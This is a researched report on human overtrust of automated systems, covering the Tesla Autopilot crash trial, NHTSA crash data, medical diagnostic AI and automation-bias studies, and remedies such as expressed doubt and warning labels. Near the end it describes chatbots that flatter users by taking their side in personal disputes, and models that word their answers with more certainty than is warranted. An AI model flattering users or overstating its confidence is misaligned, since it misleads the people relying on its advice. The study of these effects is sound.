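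The influence was easy to undo. When the assistant switched to protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Overall, about a third of the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they started, and only one ended up less protective.

The cadets had a belief of their own to weigh against the advice, unlike the people trying to remember a symbol they had seen only briefly. Many wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Half of them still moved towards the first recommendation, but their belief gave them a position to return to once the assistant stopped arguing against it.

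## Driver assistance: how a good record leads people to stop watching

The people in the smoke had to decide whether to follow a robot, and Scott-Sharoni's simulated car tested whether people obeyed an agent. A driver with partial automation has the duller job of watching a machine that nearly always steers well and taking over when it doesn't. On a real road, that driver can overtrust the car just by looking away.

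On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S on a dark rural road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and looked away from the road to reach for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple who had stopped there to look at the stars. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered a brain injury and broken bones. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla.

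### What the car could do and what the driver expected

Autopilot combined a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers class such a system as Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it at all times. The car also had collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane road.

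The cruise control held the car to 45 miles an hour there. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, which overrode the limit and left Autosteer running. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake.

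McGee testified that he had known the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. But he had also expected the car to protect him if he made a mistake. According to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot* (2025), he told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much," and said he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. Lee and See would call this a lack of specificity in his trust, since he was right about what the car did at stop signs and wrong about what it did at parked cars.

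People can therefore overtrust a car, as McGee did, without believing that it drives itself. In a Tesla-commissioned survey of 675 drivers in Germany, 47 (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

According to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), McGee said he had become "potentially, in my opinion, too comfortable" as he "continued to have good, successful drives". The car's logs fit this account. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the last drive he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Until that evening, ignoring the warnings had led only to brief stops at the roadside.

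### The argument over fault

The plaintiffs' lawyers accepted that McGee had been negligent. They argued that Tesla had made his negligence more likely by calling the system Autopilot, by letting drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and by failing to shut it off when drivers stopped paying attention. They also said the car should have braked for obstacles outside its lane.

Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash by ignoring the warnings and keeping his foot on the accelerator. It said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it.

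Tesla has a stronger argument on causation than on design. Drivers without Autopilot also drop phones, and some have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought McGee felt free to reach for the phone because the car would "pick up his slack". But she conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and that she had no data showing the name confused people. Still, someone who looks down in an ordinary car soon feels it drift, which is a strong reason to look up again. Autosteer removes that reason, though nobody can know whether this made the difference that evening.

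The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in the summer of 2026. The percentages divide legal responsibility, so they don't measure how much the car contributed to McGee's inattention.

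### Hazards in plain view

McGee's crash was an extreme case of a common pattern. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. About half had too little data or turned out to have other explanations. In 211 of the rest, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024).

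NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 crashes with good enough records to time, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In 82% of 135 crashes, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour is 11 seconds.

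These figures cover drivers who crashed, not those who looked up and braked in time, so they don't show that 82% of all people using Autopilot are not watching. The regulator gives no matching figure for drivers of ordinary cars, who hit visible objects too. The files also can't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent, because Tesla generally received automatic notice of a crash only if it set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police record. That gap weakens Tesla's published comparisons, which typically count such deployments.

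The findings about design are firmer. Many of these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, which relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel as he searched for his phone. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, while other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Drivers who want to keep Autosteer on therefore learn not to steer. NHTSA called this a mismatch between a system that could do a lot and weak controls on how people used it.

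NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other companies use words such as "assist" and "team". The concern is plausible, given the effect of labelling the mentor an expert in Krop and colleagues' study, but NHTSA did not test whether drivers would have behaved differently if the same system had another name.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and had updated nearly 99% of the cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked after noting 20 crashes in cars that had it.

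Other makers have had similar crashes. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and three people died. In the Philadelphia crash, the board's investigators found that neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered, although the driver ahead had just swerved around the same stopped vehicles. David Shepardson reported that one of the two Ford drivers was impaired by alcohol, so automation wasn't the only cause. The board, which can't regulate carmakers, asked for driver monitoring that detects distraction better and for changes to reduce speeding with BlueCruise.

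### How success wears down checking

The process starts with success. Each uneventful drive is a reason to trust the car, but a weaker one than it feels. Suppose a car would miss a serious hazard on one trip in 50. The chance that it gets through 40 trips without missing one is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

so nearly half of the owners of such a car would have a perfect record after 40 trips. McGee had driven through the junction 30 or 40 times before. Tesla's lawyer argued that this left the dropped phone as the only possible cause. But the same record could also have taught McGee to expect too much. If he had watched the road on those trips, they showed that he and the car could handle the junction together, and said little about what the car would do alone.

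Next, people check the system less. Ullrich and colleagues simulated this in *The Development of Overtrust* by asking 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed the cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a tedious drive to a village where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth, it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if nobody intervened.

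| | Trust (0–10) | Checks per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, when the robot failed | 3.4 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58%) were dead. If everyone had checked on random days at the third week's average rate, and a single check during the failure had been enough to save the cat, only about 30% would have died. The average probably hides a large group who had almost stopped checking. The same may be true of drivers, in which case measuring their average attention would reveal little about those most likely to crash.

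Early warnings wore off quickly. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot botching a meal, and they trusted it much less than those who had seen it succeed (3.5 against 6.5). After one good week, the ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the video nor customer reviews, good or bad, had a detectable effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. This suggests that warnings in a car manual may not outlast a few months of good drives.

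The experiment is limited evidence of overtrust. Three weeks without a fault is a fair reason to trust a feeding machine more, and the researchers had planned the failure to catch people out. They also had no comparison group whose robot failed occasionally from the start, so they couldn't rule out that participants checked less partly because they were tired of the drive to the village. The cat was imaginary, although participants said they would have behaved much the same in reality.

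People who check less also learn less about the system. A driver who looks down for five seconds on an empty road finds everything in order on looking up, but hasn't learned whether the car would have coped with an obstacle. Drivers also miss small faults that might have warned them. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that as people's trust grows, they also start to use a system in places it can't handle, such as a winding mountain road, so faults become more likely just as fewer people are looking for them.

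When a serious fault comes, a driver who has stopped watching is slow to recover because they have to look up, work out what is happening and then act. They may have very little time to do this. McGee's car covered its last 150 feet in the 1.65 seconds after Autopilot switched off, whereas a driver who had been watching would have had 11 seconds to react.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the system for long, tiring stretches and handle the occasional emergency. Because operators no longer do the routine work, they lose practice in the skills they need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before. People who buy cars with lane-keeping usually don't get this training, though plant operators may.

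### When better accuracy does and doesn't help

If people watch a system less as it improves, some of the improvement is lost. Let *e* be the share of uses in which the system makes an error and *c* the chance that the user catches it. Then

$$\text{uncaught errors per use} = e(1-c)$$

A hypothetical system errs 10% of the time, and its users catch 80% of the errors, so the rate of uncaught errors is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2.0%. Its successor errs only 2% of the time, but users have relaxed and catch just 5% of the errors, so the rate is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. The successor errs one-fifth as often, but its users are hardly any safer. If they also use it twice as often, the total number of uncaught errors nearly doubles.

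| Invented system | Errors | Caught | Uses | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, closely watched | 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 20 |
| More accurate, hardly watched | 2% | 5% | 1,000 | 19 |
| The same system, used twice as often | 2% | 5% | 2,000 | 38 |
| Far more accurate, never watched | 0.5% | 0% | 2,000 | 10 |

The last row shows a way out. Users can't miss more errors than the system makes, so a new system is safer per use, however careless people become, whenever

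$$e_{\text{new}} < e_{\text{old}}(1-c_{\text{old}})$$

In the example, any error rate below 2% meets the condition, which would be much harder to meet if people had been excellent at catching errors. If they had caught 99% of the old system's errors, only one would have got through in every 1,000 uses, and switching to the more accurate system would have raised that to 19. Improvements in accuracy are therefore most dangerous where safety depended mostly on a vigilant person, as it does on an ordinary road with a competent driver.

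The invented fall in vigilance, from 80% to 5%, is also steep. In the cat experiment, people checked on 46% of days in the first week and 33% in the third, so the share of days without a check rose from 54% to 67%. A robot that began to fail about a fifth less often would have offset that rise. If real users relax only this much, the drop in checking won't cancel out most gains in accuracy. But three weeks is short, and vigilance may keep falling for months.

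The formula also treats all errors alike. An improved system may have lost its small, obvious errors and kept the rare, serious ones, so harm can rise even as the number of errors falls. But extra use doesn't always add harm. If people used to handle the other 1,000 cases themselves and made more than 18 harmful errors, the 38 in the table are an improvement. Tesla similarly argued in court that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. That could well be true of driver assistance, but testing it would require reliable crash rates with and without the system on comparable roads, which the regulator's files don't include.

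OpenAI raised the same worry about chatbots in its 2023 report on GPT-4, warning that a model's false statements could become more dangerous as the model became more truthful, because users build trust when it is right about subjects they know. OpenAI did not measure this risk. The experiment by Jones and colleagues supports part of the warning, since a good record made assistants more persuasive when participants saw the correct answers.

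On subjects people know little about, though, they may already do almost no checking. Participants in the film trivia experiments copied nearly everything the chatbot told them, so *c* was already close to zero, and a more accurate chatbot would have given them fewer wrong answers. The worry applies more to people who still check, such as a programmer who reads through a chatbot's code before running it. They also get less feedback than a driver does when they check less carefully, because a crash is obvious and a false sentence in a report can go unnoticed for years.

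## Medical advice: when deferring to a machine is right and when it is not

A competent driver who looks away gives up a useful check, because he can see a stopped car as well as the machine can. In medicine, the person checking the machine may be less accurate than it is. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

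*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils that antibiotics haven't helped. They can ask questions, order tests or commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the findings they ask for. If they order a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same care as the actual diagnosis.

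MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors who debate each case. One ranks the most likely diseases, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the debate, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. With the debate, the system asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it.

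The system is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because in the 2025 version it did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

### What the simulation leaves out

The physicians in the 2025 version were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists. In practice, a generalist who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, so a score for generalists working alone understates what a hospital can do. The 2026 comparison also used individual physicians rather than specialist teams.

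None of the patients in the hard cases were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. That rate matters a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and two have a brain tumour. A system that wrongly flagged a tumour in 5% of the others would frighten about 50 people, and perhaps lead to scans for all of them, to find the two who had one.

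The test also gives its findings as text in clinical language, which means somebody has already looked at the patient and decided what to write down. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) raises the same limitation in a study that used real emergency patients, since clinicians also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. David Reich of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in that study, thought the AI might be "ready for prime time" but said that how to use it to improve care was an open question.

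That question can't be answered from MAI-DxO's scores either, because they measure only diagnosis, not treatment or recovery. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

The physicians and MAI-DxO worked separately in the simulation, so the results show which was more accurate, but not whether a physician who saw the system's diagnosis would follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

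### Doctors who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this by planting errors in a chatbot's advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references or both. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set with errors inserted into three of the six.

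Physicians with the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with the flawed advice did so in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 27). On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, physicians averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice.

Those figures cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups were assigned sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap arose on the other three, and the physicians assigned flawed advice got about 62% of those right. They evidently resisted many of the errors or never saw them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

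The trial had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a chatbot that is wrong half the time is worse than none. The physicians may also have been reasonable to trust GPT-4o, since the unaltered model would have given them good advice on these cases.

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Next to each image was a rating supposedly from a new AI product. These ratings were right for the first ten images, which gave the product a good record, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

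| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy over the last 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is an average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. They may have made some of those mistakes without any suggestion, because the comparison is only between right and wrong suggestions.

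*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. The review adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

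In the mammogram study, radiologists made errors by following suggested ratings. They were told that an AI product had produced the ratings and were given ten correct examples, both of which are reasons to think a machine competent. Friendliness had little to do with the results, since a suggested rating can hardly seem friendly.

### Patients who can't check the answer

Someone asked the online service HealthTap whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no, because such air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The answer from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader with no medical training has little basis for choosing between the two answers, and the vaguer one may even sound more careful.

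Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used 150 HealthTap questions to study how lay people judge AI answers. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They ran three experiments with about 100 participants each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

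In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer written by | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as they trusted the doctors' (the 0.21-point gap could be due to chance). Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly either.

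Shekar and colleagues call this dangerous, but their accuracy grading weakens the claim. They counted an answer as low in accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, even if one physician judged it accurate and three others judged it possibly accurate. Such an answer is very different from the claim that ginger beats chemotherapy, which people found more credible from a chattier assistant. The graders also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. In a later check, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while physicians who didn't know it found no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been about as good as a doctor's.

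The doctors also wrote less clearly. One of them, advising a football player on taping fingers, misspelled several words. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5 and of the AI's at about 4.5. Some of the trust in the AI may have come from its clearer writing rather than its medical content. Warmth is a less likely explanation, because a computer analysis of emotional tone found no significant difference between the three kinds of answer. Participants didn't rate warmth themselves, however.

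These people only imagined being the patient, and they rated ready-made answers without any conversation. In real use, a person has to describe their own symptoms and decide what to ask. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well that works with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios as if they were the patient, then said what might be wrong and what they would do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

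On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios, but people who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%. They chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time, and did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important symptoms, and sometimes missed the right suggestion when the model made it. The second failure is a kind of underreliance, but it seems to come from not recognising good advice rather than from distrust.

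The models in that experiment are old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But a high score on written cases doesn't guarantee good advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that a health chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, yet told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. A patient with ketoacidosis can't tell that this answer is worse than the one about strokes.

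### Why following everything can be sensible

If people can't spot the errors, it may be unfair to blame them for following the advice. Suppose, as in Microsoft's emergency cases, that a system diagnoses 80 patients in 100 correctly and a physician working alone diagnoses 47. A physician who follows every recommendation gets 80 diagnoses right but also accepts all 20 of the system's errors. Their overreliance is therefore 100%, yet they may still be doing the best they can for their patients.

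A second physician checks each recommendation and is quite good at it, rejecting only 10% of the 80 right ones and catching half of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting right recommendations loses 8 correct diagnoses. The physician finds the right diagnosis for half of the wrong ones they catch, which gains 5. The total is 77 correct diagnoses, three fewer than without the checking.

In general, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *u* the share of right advice that the user rejects, and *c* the share of wrong advice that the user replaces with a right answer. Then

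$$\text{accuracy with checking} = a(1-u) + (1-a)c$$

and checking beats following everything only if

$$\frac{c}{u} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an adviser is right 80% of the time, a user who sometimes overrides it will do better than one who always follows it only if they are more than four times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to reject a right one. The second physician corrects 25% of wrong recommendations and rejects 10% of right ones, a ratio of only 2.5. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. People who are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, like the readers Steyvers and colleagues studied, will rarely come close to that.

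In the mammogram experiment, a standard example of automation bias, the inexperienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, but they would have done better by copying every suggestion. On the last 40 images, copying would have scored 70%, against an estimated 62% for these radiologists. They lost more by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as they would have by copying.

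The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial are a counterexample. Anyone who copied all the flawed recommendations would have got at most half of the cases right, but these physicians got 76% right. Their own judgement helped a great deal because they were good at the task and the advice, with its planted errors, was bad.

The argument for deference depends first on the adviser being better at the case in hand. MAI-DxO's 83% accuracy was measured on patients who all had something seriously wrong with them. It is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a healthy person with a headache, and a physician who applied the figure to that person would be overtrusting the system. For a member of the public, the relevant accuracy is that of the whole conversation, which is affected by what the person forgets to mention. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, this was far below the accuracy of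 the model alone.

Counting diagnoses also treats all mistakes as equal. The second physician gained 5 correct diagnoses and lost 8, so checking is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are, on average, more than 1.6 times as harmful as the ones it causes. That could easily be true if the physician checks hardest where an error would be fatal. For example, overruling a machine that recommends sending home someone with chest pain leads, at worst, to an unnecessary night in hospital.

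The calculation changes again if the physician has information the machine lacks. For example, a patient may look grey and frightened, but no one has noted it in the record. Such evidence raises *c* without raising *u* much, and text-based tests leave it out. A physician who has only read the same notes has a weaker case for overruling a machine that interprets them better.

The formula leaves out a longer-term risk. If every physician follows the system on every patient, nobody is in a position to notice that it keeps missing the same disease. A hospital could therefore have good reason to want some independent diagnoses, even if they are worse on average than the machine's. It could learn from the disagreements without acting on the independent diagnoses. The same concern applies to cars that nobody watches, because better accuracy can make up for lost vigilance only if somebody knows how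 accurate the cars are.

"Overtrust" is still a meaningful term, but the medical trials did not measure how many mistakes people expected. A physician who follows all of a machine's advice and expects no mistakes will be less likely to reassess the case when a patient fails to improve.

### The cost of refusing good advice

People also turn down machines that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do on their course. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

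If a diagnostic system is right 80% of the time and a physician is right 47% of the time, a physician who abandons the system after its first misdiagnosis would make 33 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients. That first misdiagnosis would come, on average, at about the fifth patient.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people a numerical estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants adjusted their own estimates further towards the same number when they believed an algorithm had produced it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model after seeing its mistakes, whereas Logg's typically had no chance to see any. People may start out inclined to trust an algorithm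 and then judge its errors too harshly.

Logg and colleagues also found that people who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The physicians who rated AI answers lower once they knew the source may have had a similar prejudice.

A trial with American doctors suggests that they can miss much of the help a chatbot could give them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a chatbot and conventional references with physicians who had only the references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone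 scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

The physicians may never have received good advice from the chatbot, rather than having ignored it. Getting its best answer depended on asking well, as it did for the members of the public who left out their symptoms. Training may help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of an assistant that listens in during an appointment, cites later work in which physicians seemed to gain more from AI if they had been taught to use it or if it was built into the way they worked.

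The same waste occurs outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on a wide range of tasks. People working with an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better one, pairs tended to do worse when it was the AI and better when it was the human. People who are better than the machine at a task are presumably also better at seeing when it has gone wrong. A generalist facing one of Microsoft's hardest cases needs the system's help because they lack the knowledge they would also need to catch its mistakes.

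## Warnings, expressed doubt and forced pauses: what reduces overtrust

A warning can stop a doctor from copying a machine's mistakes and still leave patients worse off, if it also makes the doctor reject correct diagnoses. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore defines appropriate reliance as two things at once: following advice that helps and rejecting advice that doesn't. If a share *a* of the advice is right, a remedy changes accuracy by

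$$(1-a)\times\text{gain on wrong advice} - a\times\text{loss on right advice}$$

where the gain is the rise in correct final answers when the advice is wrong, and the loss is the fall in correct final answers when it is right. As with a physician who checks a diagnostic system, the better the adviser, the harder it is for the gain to make up for the loss.

Remedies also differ in what they change. Expressions of doubt and notices about mistakes make a machine seem less competent. Warnings that a chatbot flatters people, or has a motive for persuading them, aim to make it seem less warm, because people judge warmth by what they think its intentions are. Forced pauses require more effort from the user, as do alarms that sound when a driver looks away from the road.

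### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer, and let them all search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For some people, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

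| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, overreliance fell from 67% to 52%, with no harm when the AI was right. Only the overall gain, from 63.9% to 72.8%, comes from a test the researchers planned in advance. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. People without the AI still did best, but this AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

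It is odd that the expressed doubt worked, because Kim and colleagues had added it at random, to right answers as often as to wrong ones. It was aimed at the machine's apparent competence, but it probably worked largely by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the answers worded with doubt and 23% of the others.

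Random doubt would do harm if the AI were better. When an answer carried impersonal doubt, people were 15 points more accurate if the AI was wrong, but 12 points less accurate if it was right. With an AI that is right half the time, this is a gain of about 2 points. If the same effects held for one that is right 80% of the time, the result would be

$$0.2\times 15.2 - 0.8\times 11.7 \approx -6.3$$

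or a loss of about 6 points. First-person doubt would cost about 1 point. Current models are right far more often than the one in this experiment, so a developer who wants to use doubt has to attach it mainly to the answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence contains some of the information needed to do this.

First-person doubt also lowered people's wish to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while impersonal doubt did not. Neither kind made people detectably slower overall, but people who saw impersonal doubt spent longer on the doubtful answers than on the others (2.2 minutes against 1.8). Ratings of the system's general trustworthiness stayed about the same, so people seem to have doubted particular answers without thinking much less of the system.

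The way an AI words its confidence strongly affects how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". A model that says it is completely sure when it should be only fairly sure could therefore mislead many people.

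More elaborate displays of uncertainty haven't clearly improved on a plain phrase of doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared versions that showed uncertainty at different levels, from single words to the whole answer. Average confidence in the model's answers stayed between 3.44 and 3.62 out of 5. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but no version detectably widened that gap.

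*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.6 out of 7). Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. These results are self-reported, so they don't rule out an effect on how often people followed wrong answers.

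### Warnings that change opinions of the machine

A standing notice is the easiest remedy to add, but people are tired of it. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mostly knew that AI makes mistakes, and they rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly. They preferred concrete advice such as "double-check for accuracy". These ratings show only which wording people like, and they might ignore the wording they prefer just as readily.

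There is some direct evidence that the standard warning about AI mistakes doesn't work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, lists a trial in which Kıyak and colleagues had medical students use ChatGPT for diagnosis with or without this warning. According to the trial's title, such warnings fail. This is unsurprising, since a warning that appears beside every answer can at best lower trust in all of them and can't help anyone tell which answer is wrong.

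Labels about flattery have a similar problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested several labels on people who got advice on personal relationships from a chatbot that took their side. A label that only disclosed the adviser was an AI had no effect. Labels that described sycophancy and its effects changed how people saw the chatbot, but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

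One explanation the researchers offer is that people don't think a general warning applies to them. Someone who has just heard that they were right in a quarrel may accept that chatbots flatter people and still believe they deserved this compliment. Another is that a detailed label makes people feel they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

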